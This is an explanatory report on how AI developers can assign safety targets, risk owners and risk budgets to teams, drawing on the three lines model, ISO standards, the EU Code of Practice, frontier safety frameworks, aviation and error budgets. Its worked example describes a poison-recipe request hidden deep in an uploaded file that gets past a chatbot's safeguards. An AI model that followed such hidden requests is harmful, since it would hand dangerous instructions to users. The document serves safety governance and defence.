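# Assigning accountability for safety targets to product and engineering teams inside AI developers

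## What it means to make a team accountable for a safety target

AI developers set company-wide safety goals, such as fewer harmful answers, faster repair of security flaws and lower emissions from data centres. Meeting these goals depends on the work of product, research and engineering teams, which have their own managers, deadlines and budgets. Making a team accountable for a safety target means giving it a figure to reach by a certain date and having someone answer for the result.

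An invented company's chatbot gives a harmful answer, such as instructions for self-injury or a recipe for a poison, in 20 of every 100,000 conversations. The chief executive promises the board that she will cut the rate to 5 per 100,000 by 31 December. She cannot lower it herself, but at least six teams can affect it, and each would need a different target. The numbers below are illustrations, not industry norms.

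| Team | How its work affects the rate | A figure it could have to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Trains the base model on a very large body of text, dangerous knowledge included | Weapon or poison instructions in at most 1 document per million, in a random sample of the training text |
| Post-training | Adjusts the base model so that it follows instructions but declines dangerous requests | Harmful answers to at most 0.5% of a fixed set of hostile test prompts, with refusals of harmless requests below 2% |
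| Product | Chooses features such as memory, web search and file upload | No new feature adds more than 0.5 harmful answers per 100,000 conversations in its trial |
| Infrastructure | Runs the servers, and with them the filter that screens answers before users see them | The filter screens 99.99% of answers |
| Security | Handles reports of ways round the safeguards | A fix within 7 days of each serious report |
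| Central safety | Defines "harmful" and measures the rate | Two reviewers agree on 95% of a sample of answers |

Only the product team's figure is in the same unit as the chief executive's promise. Central safety's figure concerns how well the rate is measured. Measurement doesn't prevent harm by itself, but without it nobody would know whether the rate had fallen. Working out how six such different figures could add up to a company-wide 5 is a separate and hard problem.

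A safety target is a measurable safety result with a threshold and a date, such as "5 per 100,000 by 31 December" rather than "make the chatbot safer". A team target applies to one team or division rather than the whole company. Responsibility is the duty to do a piece of work, and forty engineers in post-training can share it. Accountability is the duty to answer for a result and bear the consequences of missing it. It is much harder to share, because if forty people answer for the same figure, each can blame the others. A risk owner is therefore one named person who answers for keeping one risk within its limit. Some laws require companies to name such people. The risk owner need not head the team that does most of the work, since one risk can involve several teams.

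### The three lines model

Banks, manufacturers and public bodies have for years divided these roles using the three lines model, which came out of internal auditing. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, publishes the model. The current text dates from 8 July 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, and replaces an earlier position paper. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, notes that the revision keeps the core structure.

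*Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, by the risk and governance writer Norman Marks, quotes the new definitions of the three lines. Management is the first line, which owns the risks and designs and runs the controls. Second-line roles "provide specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge". Internal audit, the third line, gives independent assurance that the whole arrangement works. It may advise but takes on no management duties.

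In the invented company, pre-training, post-training, product and infrastructure all belong to the first line. Under this model, these teams own the harm rate because they build and run the chatbot. Central safety advises them, measures their results and disputes their claims, but does not own the rate. Internal audit would check, among other things, whether post-training ran the tests it reported and whether central safety counted properly.

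Real departments fit the scheme less well. The 2013 version named six examples of second-line functions, including security, quality and compliance. Marks complains that the 2026 version names none and defines the second line broadly enough to include half the company. His example is information security, which does first-line work when it designs and operates controls, and second-line work when it advises and challenges other departments. A central safety team at an AI developer can easily end up in the same position. If it writes the chatbot's filter and also measures how many harmful answers get past it, the team is checking its own work, whatever the organisation chart shows. It therefore makes sense to assign the lines by task rather than by department.

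More fundamentally, Marks cannot see which decision by a board or senior manager the model changes. IIA leaders told him in 2013 that it was meant to explain what internal audit does, not to serve as a framework for companies to adopt. Some companies adopted it anyway, and the IIA now presents it to boards as a governance framework. For safety targets, the model is most useful as a vocabulary for quickly asking whether the people who report a figure also have to meet it.

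### Activities, outcomes and limits

Teams can have targets of quite different kinds, and the choice settles much of what accountability will mean in practice.

An activity target measures work done, such as the post-training team completing 40 safety reviews by June. The team controls this almost completely, and anyone can check it, but the reviews may not change the rate of harmful answers. An outcome target measures what the company cares about, in this case that rate. But the rate also changes for reasons outside the team's control. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets round a model's refusals, can spread online over a weekend and double the rate even if the team does everything right.

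Some targets are limits that the company must never cross. For example, an AI developer might decide not to release any model that can give a novice working instructions for a biological weapon. Averages are unsuitable for such a target because neither eleven good months nor a gain on another measure offsets one breach.

It is also hard to prove that a team has met a limit. Suppose a post-training team runs 10,000 test prompts against the limit and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.03%. The result is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with about 300 failures in a million similar requests. Even this assumes that the test prompts resemble what real users will type. A team with a limit therefore has to answer for how thoroughly it tested and for stopping when it found a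 failure, at least as much as for a record of no failures.

### Where the practice comes from

An AI developer that gives its product team a quarterly safety target is following the old practice of dividing a company's goals among its managers. Peter Drucker named this practice "management by objectives" in *The Practice of Management* in 1954. Each manager helps write objectives that derive from the company's, then judges their own work against them. Technology companies know a descendant of this method as "objectives and key results", which Andy Grove developed at Intel and the investor John Doerr brought to Google in 1999.

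Accountants added a stricter requirement through responsibility accounting, which American companies adopted in the same period. This system divides a firm into centres, puts a manager in charge of each, and reports the centre's costs or profits to that manager. Under its controllability rule, managers answer only for what they control. A plant manager answers for scrap and overtime, but not for the rent on the building if head office signed the lease. The reasons for the rule are fairness and incentives, since a penalty for something a manager cannot affect makes him worse off without changing what he does.

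The rule that managers answer only for what they control appeals to engineers who fear being blamed for other people's decisions. Taken literally, though, it pushes a company towards activity targets, because a team rarely controls anything else in full. It also takes no account of how well a team prepares for what it can't control. A post-training team can't choose what users type, but it can test the model against the worst of it, much as a warehouse manager can check the roof before a storm. A looser reading, under which managers answer for what they can substantially influence, fits safety work better but is less clear, because two managers can disagree about what "substantially" covers.

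The environmental standard ISO 14001 uses a looser test. It is one of the management-system standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which describe how an organisation should set policy, plan, check and correct itself in a given field. The final draft of ISO's *Environmental management systems* requires a company deciding what its environmental system covers to consider its "authority and ability to exercise control and influence" over the whole life of its products. This clause defines the scope of a company's system, not the grounds for judging a manager, so it does not directly contradict the accountants. But a company that follows both will have duties for which no single manager answers under the strict controllability rule.

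The fourth edition of ISO 14001, ISO's *Environmental management systems* (2026), replaced the 2015 edition. The certification company DNV gives its publication date as 15 April. The counterpart for artificial intelligence is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO publishes jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission. The first edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), is still current, and India has adopted it unchanged.

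Both standards put objectives in clause 6.2. The AI version, quoted here from the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), reads: "The organization shall establish AI objectives at relevant functions and levels." The phrase "at relevant functions and levels" comes from the core text shared by all ISO management-system standards and was not written specifically for AI. When planning how to meet an objective, the organisation must determine what it will do, what resources it will need, who will be responsible, when it will finish and how it will evaluate the results.

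Clause 6.2 is the nearest thing to an international rule that safety goals must reach individual teams, but it is weaker than it looks. The organisation decides which functions and levels are "relevant", so a developer could probably defend to a certifier a choice to set one objective for the board, another for its safety department and none for its product teams. Objectives must be measurable only "if practicable", so an ISO objective need not be a safety target in the sense above. The clause also requires only that someone be responsible for each objective, which is less than being accountable for it. The Bureau of Indian Standards text reserves "accountable" for the governing body, typically a board of directors, which it defines as the people answerable for the organisation's performance and conformance. The environmental standard applies the word to top management, whose duties in ISO's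 final draft begin with "taking accountability for the effectiveness" of the system. A company could therefore satisfy clause 6.2 by naming someone responsible for every objective, even if nobody below top management bears any consequence for missing one.

The standards also do not settle whether to focus on activities or outcomes. ISO/IEC 42001 includes both, defining effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out planned activities and achieves planned results. ISO describes the 2026 edition of its environmental standard as a move from maintaining processes to delivering results that organisations can track, with stronger accountability for leaders. That description is partly promotional. DNV reports that the revisers aimed to clarify existing requirements and limit new ones, and the foreword to the standard lists few other changes. The standard also sets no level of environmental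 performance, so two companies in the same business can have different performance goals and both conform. Certification can therefore confirm that an AI developer has a process for setting targets, but not whether 5 harmful answers per 100,000 was the right target or whether the company met it.

### What a team controls and what the company needs

Suppose the invented company does everything properly, and all six teams accept the figures in the table. In November, the product team launches file upload. A user hides a request for a poison recipe on page 40 of a long document, and the chatbot supplies the recipe.

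The pre-training team had kept the recipe because it appeared in an ordinary chemistry text, and the team was within its threshold. The post-training team had passed its test, in which every prompt was short. Few people in the product team's trial had uploaded anything so long, so the feature stayed under 0.5. The infrastructure team's filter screened the answer and let it through, but that team is accountable only for whether the filter runs. The security team had received a report of the trick four days earlier and had three days left before its deadline. The central safety team's reviewers agreed that the answer was harmful when they saw it. Every team met its target, but the trick spread, and the company ended the year at 9 per 100,000 instead of 5.

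The chief executive could make the post-training team accountable for the live harm rate. They are the people best placed to change the model's behaviour, but they would also be answering for a feature that the product team launched and a filter that infrastructure runs, which the controllability rule is meant to prevent. She could give them power over the launch as well, but would then need to decide who may overrule whom. Or she could keep the 5 as a company-wide target and answer for it herself. The target would then cover everything, including the accuracy of the filter, which the table assigns to nobody. But she also answers for revenue, hiring and the lease, and no engineer would have a particular reason to find out what the filter misses.

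## Naming an owner for each risk

In the hypothetical company, no engineer was responsible for what happened between file upload and the filter. Assigning that risk to one person achieves little unless that person also has the means to manage it. The owner needs to know how much of the risk the company will tolerate, and needs staff, money and the authority to stop work. They also need someone to turn to when another team refuses to help, and a reason to care if they fail.

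The table shows such an assignment for Priya Nair, the company's head of product. In this example, users hold 200,000 conversations with uploaded files every week.

| Part of the assignment | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The chatbot gives a harmful answer because of something in an uploaded file |
| Named person | Priya Nair, head of product |
| Limit | From 1 March, at most 1 harmful answer per 100,000 conversations with an uploaded file; 14 or more in four weeks counts as a breach |
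| Resources | Two engineers from post-training and one from infrastructure until September, computing time for 50,000 test files a week, and access to the security team's reports |
| Authority | She may switch file upload off at any hour without asking anyone |
| Escalation | To the chief executive within one working day, after a breach or if another team refuses a fix |
| Consequence of a miss | File upload stays off until a retest succeeds; Nair explains the breach to the board in writing, and it counts in her annual review |

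The threshold is 14 to allow for chance. Over four weeks and 800,000 conversations, a true rate exactly at the limit would produce 8 harmful answers on average, but the count would vary. If harmful answers occur independently and at a steady rate (a Poisson process), 9 or more would turn up in about 41% of four-week periods, so a rule that called this a breach would often penalize Nair for bad luck. A count of 14 or more would turn up only about 3% of the time. However, the higher threshold makes the alarm slower. If the true rate doubled, the count would reach 14 in about 73% of periods. These figures assume that central safety finds every harmful answer, but it will miss some.

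Nair can switch off file upload, but she can't rewrite the infrastructure team's filter. Under the accountants' controllability rule, managers should be judged only on what they can control, so she could fairly object to owning a risk that depends on the filter. The borrowed engineers and the line to the chief executive give her some influence over it, and without them her role would mainly be to take the blame.

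A harder objection is that Nair probably doesn't want to use the switch, because file upload is popular and a head of product benefits when people use the product. The head of central safety would be quicker to turn it off, but she knows less about the feature and, if she owned the risk, would be measuring her own results. European regulators have chosen people like Nair as owners and assigned someone else to monitor them.

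### Who holds which role under the EU code

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it treats as carrying "systemic risk", the risk of harm on a very large scale. Developers can meet these duties in one way by following the Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Commitment 8 of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the allocation of responsibility.

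Its first measure, 8.1, distinguishes four roles and lets each company distribute them to suit its structure. It also describes a standard arrangement, and a company that adopts it is presumed to comply. Under this arrangement, executives who run the activities that create the risks, such as the head of research or the head of product, also own those risks. They delegate parts of that ownership to the managers of particular research areas or products.

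At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, handles support and monitoring, which includes carrying out the risk assessments. This person must not also run research or product development. A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, oversees the whole process. Someone such as the head of internal audit provides assurance, meaning an independent opinion for the board on whether the process is adequate, with outside help where appropriate. Smaller companies can use lighter versions, such as a single board member in place of the oversight committee.

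This is close to the three lines model with a board committee on top. It is also firmer than the IIA's text at the point Marks found vague, because it specifies what a second-line executive may not do. But the ban covers only research and product development, so a chief risk officer whose staff both write the chatbot's filter and measure what gets past it would probably satisfy the rule.

Measure 8.2 requires management to oversee the staff, money, access to information, and computing power that go with each role. Computing power matters more at an AI developer than elsewhere because a large safety test can need the same chips that another team wants for training. The Code sets no amounts and requires only that these resources be "appropriate" for the risks.

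Measure 8.3 of the Code describes risk culture through examples: leaders explain the safety framework to staff, people can challenge decisions, incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the company doesn't retaliate against anyone who reports a risk to the authorities. Another example, an anonymous survey of whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns, would produce a figure that a board could follow from year to year.

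Commitment 8 covers the owner and the resources in Nair's table fairly well. Limits come under Commitment 4, which has a developer define tiers of risk and decide which are acceptable. Commitment 8 doesn't give the owner the power to stop anything, and it sets no consequence for exceeding a limit. A head of product could own a systemic risk, exceed the limit, and carry on as before while fully complying with Commitment 8.

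The Code is also voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance with the Act by other means. Under the timetable it gives, the Commission has been able to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls since 2 August 2026, although developers have until August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into line. The Commission uses these powers to enforce the Act. Article 55, which lists the duties for systemic-risk models, covers evaluation, mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity, but doesn't mention risk owners. A developer outside the Code could therefore name no owner and argue that it controls its risks well enough without one.

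Signatories have less discretion because their safety frameworks must describe how they allocate responsibility. The Commission's AI Office receives the full text, though the public may get only a summary.

### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework on how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but it does not require them to name an owner for any risk. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework must describe the internal governance practices the company uses to make sure it carries out the framework, and the company chooses those practices itself. A large developer must also run an anonymous reporting channel for employees who work on these risks and pass the reports to its officers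 and directors every quarter.

The law does make a company's own promises enforceable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that a developer faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A framework that names Nair and her limit gives the state something specific to enforce, so a cautious lawyer might prefer a vague paragraph about "robust governance".

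The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further and required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The state later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes developers' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for both state laws and the EU's AI Act. Legislators have partly written into law what companies were already publishing, so it matters how much those documents contain.

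### How twelve published frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, working at the non-profit SaferAI, graded the frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025 and have since revised the study. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

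Each criterion has seven possible scores, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary provision. A score of 25% means sparse detail, 50% a structured approach with important gaps, and 75% substantial detail with minor gaps. The percentages stand for these descriptions, so 50% for risk ownership doesn't mean that half the company's risks have owners. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher gave the first scores for governance, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

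Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores on the governance criteria most closely related to ownership were as follows.

| What the framework should set out | Highest score | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns each risk | Microsoft 75% | Anthropic and NVIDIA 50%; nine others at 25% or less, including xAI at 25% |
| A management committee for risk | G42 90% | Meta 25%; nearly all others 0% |
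| Rules for go/no-go decisions on a model | Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon 75% | Four others at 50% or more; xAI and Cohere 10% |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic 75% | Microsoft, G42 and Cohere 25%; eight at 0% |
| Internal audit of AI risk management | Microsoft 50% | Anthropic and G42 25%; Google DeepMind and xAI 10%; seven at 0% |

Microsoft earned its 75% because its framework delegates authority over risk to designated senior executives. Anthropic lost marks because it had a Responsible Scaling Officer but didn't make clear whether that person owned the risks or advised on them. Only G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, set up a dedicated committee, whose members include its general counsel and the heads of responsible AI and technology risk. Google DeepMind's framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without identifying them. Amazon's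 is more specific about escalation. If a model exceeds a critical capability threshold, the evaluators report to the senior vice-president for model development, the chief security officer and the lawyers.

The contrast between the first three rows is the most useful result for assigning accountability. Ten of the twelve developers score at least 50% for go/no-go rules, but the median score for a management risk committee is 0%, and few developers name risk owners. A go/no-go rule covers only the decision about whether a model may proceed. Nair is responsible for the months that follow, when users upload 40-page documents and find tricks that nobody tested. A company can write a careful rule for launch day without making anyone responsible for those months.

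Even the go/no-go scores may be too high. Stelling and colleagues credit the six leaders with stating who decides and on what basis, but they write in their summary that final decision and veto rights are often unclear for significant actions such as pausing development.

An owner also needs a limit, and the frameworks were even weaker on this. None scored above 10% for measurable thresholds on safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. As far as its framework showed, Microsoft's designated executives had authority over risk but no numerical limit like Nair's.

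These scores are based on developers' written frameworks, not their conduct. Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA are large listed companies that almost certainly employ internal auditors, but they scored zero because their frameworks don't commit those auditors to checking AI risk. A developer with good practices scores badly if its framework lacks detail, and developers can ignore even a detailed framework. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the evaluation report that its framework had promised.

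The study also scores only whether a provision exists, so it can't distinguish a good committee from a useless one. According to the study's disclosure, SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which is relevant to G42's first-place ranking for its committee. The ownership finding still has some value, because naming an owner takes only a sentence and most of the developers had left it out of the document where readers would look for it.

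### What the newer documents add

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code (OpenAI, 2026). It has a section on "Allocation of responsibility for risk management", a subject the Code requires signatories to cover.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders oversees the framework and recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Stelling and colleagues rated this group 90% as an advisory committee, though they noted that the leadership could decide without it. Its members have the knowledge a risk owner needs, but not the authority to make the final decision.

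Anthropic's policy has changed more since the study, which scored version 2.2, from May 2025. The company rewrote it in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps the Responsible Scaling Officer as "a designated member of staff who is responsible for the implementation of this policy". The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, oversees resources, reviews major contracts and interprets the policy where it is unclear.

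The company must also publish regular Risk Reports on its models. The chief executive and the officer together decide whether each report is adequate and make any resulting deployment decisions. They then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

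This is a stronger assignment than most in the study, because one official has a say over real decisions. But it doesn't settle the question on which Anthropic lost marks, because the officer both approves deployments, which is first-line work, and oversees how others carry out the policy, which is second-line work. The officer also receives reports from staff who think the company has broken the policy, possibly through a decision the officer approved. To allow for this, version 3.4 lets staff report to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the officer, directs complaints about the officer to a board member, and requires an update to the board every quarter.

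The officer's job is also broad. The policy sets four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage their surroundings, and one for automated research. It puts one official in charge of implementing the whole policy and doesn't give each threshold its own owner.

No goal in the public version of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap has a named owner. The policy has required this list of dated goals since the February rewrite. As of 19 October 2026, it contains five goals, each with an area and a date (Anthropic, 2026). One is to build a system by 1 January 2027 that investigates attacks with little or no human help, and another is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic explains that many of the goals need people from different departments to coordinate across reporting lines, and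 hopes that publishing the goals will force that coordination. The public version contains redactions, and the full version, which goes to all full-time employees, may well include owners' names.

Anthropic's record so far is mixed. Its *Previous goals* (2026) shows that the company completed a goal on testing its safeguards almost three months early. Its automated system for finding jailbreaks matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. However, the company postponed a first study of isolated computer networks from 15 May to 30 September because it moved the resources to more general security work.

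Anthropic's goal on keeping its AI model, Claude, in line with the company's published principles was due on 1 October. Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, after doing much of the work but testing its own safety arguments less extensively than it had intended. The Roadmap now has no dated goal for alignment, the effort to make sure the models themselves don't cause harm, though Anthropic still plans to keep the published principles up to date.

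Anthropic gives a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic calls the goals "not hard commitments", and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that such public goals bind nobody. A nonbinding goal can still be useful if a particular person has to explain a miss to someone who can reject the explanation. Anthropic's explanations on the public Roadmap all use "we" instead of naming a person.

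An earlier missed deadline shows why a named owner matters. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic finished a round of model evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. According to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months so that teams wouldn't have to rush. Six months may well be the better interval, but the company changed a deadline it had missed itself, and its account doesn't name anyone who was accountable for the delay.

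## Dividing a company-wide safety target among teams

Priya Nair's limit of 1 harmful answer per 100,000 conversations covers only uploaded files. It doesn't determine how much risk other teams may run, or whether the company can meet its company-wide target if every owner stays within a limit. Companies can link team limits to that target by setting a total amount of allowed risk, called a risk budget, and giving each team a share.

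### Splitting a 1% limit

Suppose the invented company's board accepts at most a 1% chance per year of a severe incident, such as the chatbot helping someone poison a water supply. The central safety team measures the results and gets no share of the 1%. Each of the other five teams (pre-training, post-training, product, infrastructure and security) gets 0.2%, the highest acceptable chance per year that a failure in its own work causes a severe incident.

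The split works because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. Five times 0.2% is 1%, so if every team stays within its limit, the company does too, whether or not the teams' failures are independent. The sum can overstate the company's risk because it counts a year in which two teams fail once for each team. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five teams get through a year without an incident is 0.998^5, or 99.004%, which leaves a 0.996% chance of at least one incident.

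But the sum covers only failures that belong to some team. The poison recipe in November got past teams that had all met their targets. Suppose failures like this one, at the interfaces between teams, add a 0.5% yearly chance of a severe incident.

| Assumption | Yearly chance of at least one severe incident |
|---|---|
| One cause triggers all five teams' failures together | 0.2% |
| The five teams fail independently | 0.996% |
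| The five teams never fail in the same year | 1.0% |
| Independent failures, plus 0.5% at the interfaces | 1.49% |
| No two failures in the same year, plus 0.5% at the interfaces | 1.5% |

The company can therefore exceed its limit by half while every team truthfully reports meeting its target. The board could cut each team's share to 0.1% and reserve 0.5% for failures at the interfaces between teams, bringing the total back to 1%. Someone with authority over more than one team would have to own that reserve. Its size would also be a guess, because nobody has been measuring those failures.

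Giving each team an equal share of the allowed risk is convenient, but not always efficient. If the infrastructure team can halve its risk in a week and the pre-training team would have to retrain the model to do the same, an uneven split meets the company-wide target with less work. The drawback is that a team can then win a larger share by claiming that its own risk is hard to reduce.

### How aviation divides a failure rate

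Aircraft regulators have split a total this way since the 1960s. An appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how the British regulator did it for Concorde. The regulator put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them. The limit for all the systems together was therefore one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

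Checking every hazard against that collective figure proved impractical, so the regulator assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions (faults or combinations of faults that could destroy it) and divided the figure equally among them. This gave each condition a limit of one in a billion per flight hour, which regulators still use. European regulators called the choice of 100 arbitrary in their older guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*.

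The FAA's figure thus comes from a rough accident rate, a rough percentage and a guess. The FAA keeps it because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record. An AI developer could defend an equally rough split if it had a similar record to check the split against.

The British regulator also held that no single failure should foreseeably cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure was, so the number did not apply to single failures. In the invented company, each team's 0.2% is the chance that its failure alone causes a severe incident, so an aviation regulator would object to the design whatever the percentage.

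Aircraft makers must also consider how their systems interact. The FAA accepts that separate assessments may be enough where the interfaces are few and simple. Even then, the process it describes ends with an assessment of the whole aircraft. For a chatbot, this would mean testing the finished product with memory, web search and file upload all switched on, and comparing the result with the company's limit.

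An AI developer would find it harder to match aviation's failure data. A team that has never caused a severe incident would need about 1,500 years of records to show at 95% confidence that its yearly chance of causing one is below 0.2%, because 0.998^1,500 is roughly 5%. Aircraft makers avoid this problem by testing parts separately and combining their failure rates. The FAA warns that even these rates are rarely precise and asks designers to err on the side of caution. It also lets makers of complex systems skip the numerical analysis if they can rigorously show that a new system matches a proven one in every relevant respect. A newly trained model would seldom meet that condition, and a developer may replace it before anyone has learned its failure rate.

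The FAA uses probabilities only for "statistically controllable" hazards, and doesn't consider it feasible to quantify flight crew errors. For integrated systems too complex to test exhaustively, it accepts "development assurance" instead, which means disciplined checking of requirements and design, with more rigour where a failure would do more damage. An AI developer's worst risks come largely from what people do with the product and from untested software behaviour, so they fall mostly in areas where aviation doesn't rely on apportioned numbers.

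### Safeguards that fail together

If the invented company adopted the rule against single failures, a request for a poison recipe would have to get past several safeguards. Suppose there are three: refusal training, a filter on the model's answers, and a monitor that blocks suspicious accounts. A different team owns each one, and each misses 10% of dangerous requests.

If three teams each run a safeguard that misses 10% of dangerous requests, and the safeguards fail independently, 0.1% of those requests (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three, or 100 out of every 100,000. If all three safeguards miss the same requests, 10% get through, or 10,000 out of every 100,000.

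Even a small overlap in what the safeguards miss can make the calculated failure rate much too low. Suppose each of the three safeguards misses 10% of dangerous requests overall, and one trick, used in 1% of all dangerous requests, defeats all three. If their other misses are independent, about 1.1% of dangerous requests get through, almost eleven times the 0.1% expected under full independence. Nearly all of the requests that get through use that trick.

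Several safeguards can fail for the same reason, which engineers call common-cause failure. The FAA gives examples such as a faulty sensor that supplies several systems, or a mistake in the original requirements, and asks designers to confirm that systems they assumed were independent actually are. Similarly, two teams at an AI developer may train the model and the filter on the same examples of harmful requests, or test every safeguard on short prompts in English. Attackers make the problem worse because they look for shared gaps and tell others when they find one.

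*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the same problem for alignment research, where researchers usually hope that several imperfect techniques will make up for one another's weaknesses. It compares seven techniques across seven ways they can fail, and points out that combining techniques with identical weaknesses would give no more protection than using one alone.

A shared cause of failure lowers the chance of at least one incident when any one team's failure is enough to cause an incident, but raises the chance of an incident when all the safeguards must fail.

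Even if three teams each meet a target of "miss at most 10%", the share of hostile requests that gets past all three safeguards could therefore be anywhere from zero to 10%. The company needs to run the same hostile requests against all three safeguards together and make one person accountable for the combined result.

### Harm that grows with use

Another weakness of the chief executive's promise of at most 5 harmful answers per 100,000 conversations is that the total can grow with use. At 10 million conversations a month, the promise allows 500 harmful answers. If use grows tenfold, it allows 5,000, and everyone still meets the target. To keep the total at 500, the teams would have to cut the rate to 0.5 per 100,000.

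For many services a rate is the right measure. Someone playing an online game cares how often their own game fails, however many other people are playing. But someone poisoned by a chatbot user may never have used the chatbot, so the total number of poisonings matters. A company can set its overall limit as a count and give teams rates, as long as it tightens the rates as use grows. Otherwise the fastest-growing product will use up the limit that all the teams share.

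Growth can also shift use between products and raise the company's average even when every team improves. Suppose a chat app handles 80% of conversations at 3 harmful answers per 100,000, and a companion app handles 20% at 13. The company's average is 5. A year later the teams have cut their rates to 2 and 12, but the companion app has grown to half of all conversations, so the average is 7. A ceiling of 5 for each product would keep the average at or below 5 whatever the mix, but the companion team would have to cut its rate by more than half.

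### Error budgets at Google

Google already gives teams an allowance for failure. Its site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, set a target for each service, such as being available 99.9% of the time. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, which allows 43.2 minutes of downtime in 30 days. In the Datadog talk *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, a speaker credits Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded site reliability engineering at Google, with the insight that 100% is the wrong target for almost everything, because each further gain in reliability costs far more than the last.

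*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) applies an error budget to a sample game service. A target of 99.9% gives the service a budget of 1,000 failed requests per million. If the service exceeds its budget over four weeks, the team stops all changes and releases except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service is back within its target. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written review with at least one top-priority fix. Disputes about the calculation go to the chief technology officer.

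Google Cloud (2018) describes a freeze as a last resort, and the policy isn't meant as a punishment. A milder step is to agree that the team will spend more time on reliability and less on new features. In another of Google Cloud's examples, a service normally uses half its budget on routine errors, leaving half for surprises. If it exhausts its 30-day budget and nobody has found the cause, the reliability engineers block releases.

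Thurgood also answers the complaint that managers shouldn't be held responsible for what they can't control. A team may keep working on new features if another team's service caused the failure and the other team has already frozen its releases, so responsibility moves to whoever can fix the problem. Applied to Nair, the rule would let her engineers keep working on new features while the infrastructure team repaired its filter. It shouldn't let her leave file upload on in the meantime, because users would face the same danger whichever team was at fault.

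Dependence on other teams also affects the size of the budget. Under Google's rule of thumb, the "rule of the extra 9", if a service aims for 99.99% availability, each system it cannot work without must offer 99.999%. Each such system can then use up a tenth of the service's budget, and ten of them could use it all. The method is close to the Concorde calculation, with a tenth in place of a hundredth. Amazon Web Services is more sceptical about multiplying such figures. Its *Availability with dependencies* describes the result as a rough order of magnitude at best and recommends relying on fewer systems.

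Error budgets suit failures that are frequent, easy to count and minor enough to tolerate. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, teams typically set quarterly availability targets and check them weekly or even daily. Harmful answers are harder to count than failed requests, which usually show up in a server's records at once. A harmful answer can look like any other until a reviewer reads it, and reviewers may disagree about whether it is harmful.

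A release freeze also works for Google because its own changes cause most of its outages, about 70% in Thurgood's account. A new jailbreak can spread without any change by the developer, and a freeze would leave it working and might delay the fix. When a team exceeds its error budget, an AI developer should usually restrict the affected feature, as in Nair's assignment.

The method doesn't work for severe harm such as mass poisonings, because a company can't allow a certain number of them before it pauses to improve. Google notes that safety-critical systems usually have their risk tolerance built into the product definition, while the tolerance for its own services is less clearly defined.

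### Proposed limits for frontier AI

A developer needs a numerical limit on severe harm before it can divide that limit among teams. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts AI with the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of model performance that trigger extra safeguards. These are proxies for risk that don't specify how likely or how severe the harm would be. For example, under a framework quoted by Stelling and colleagues, a model is in the critical tier if it "would uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario". That may be a sensible test for stopping development, but it doesn't provide a number to divide among teams.

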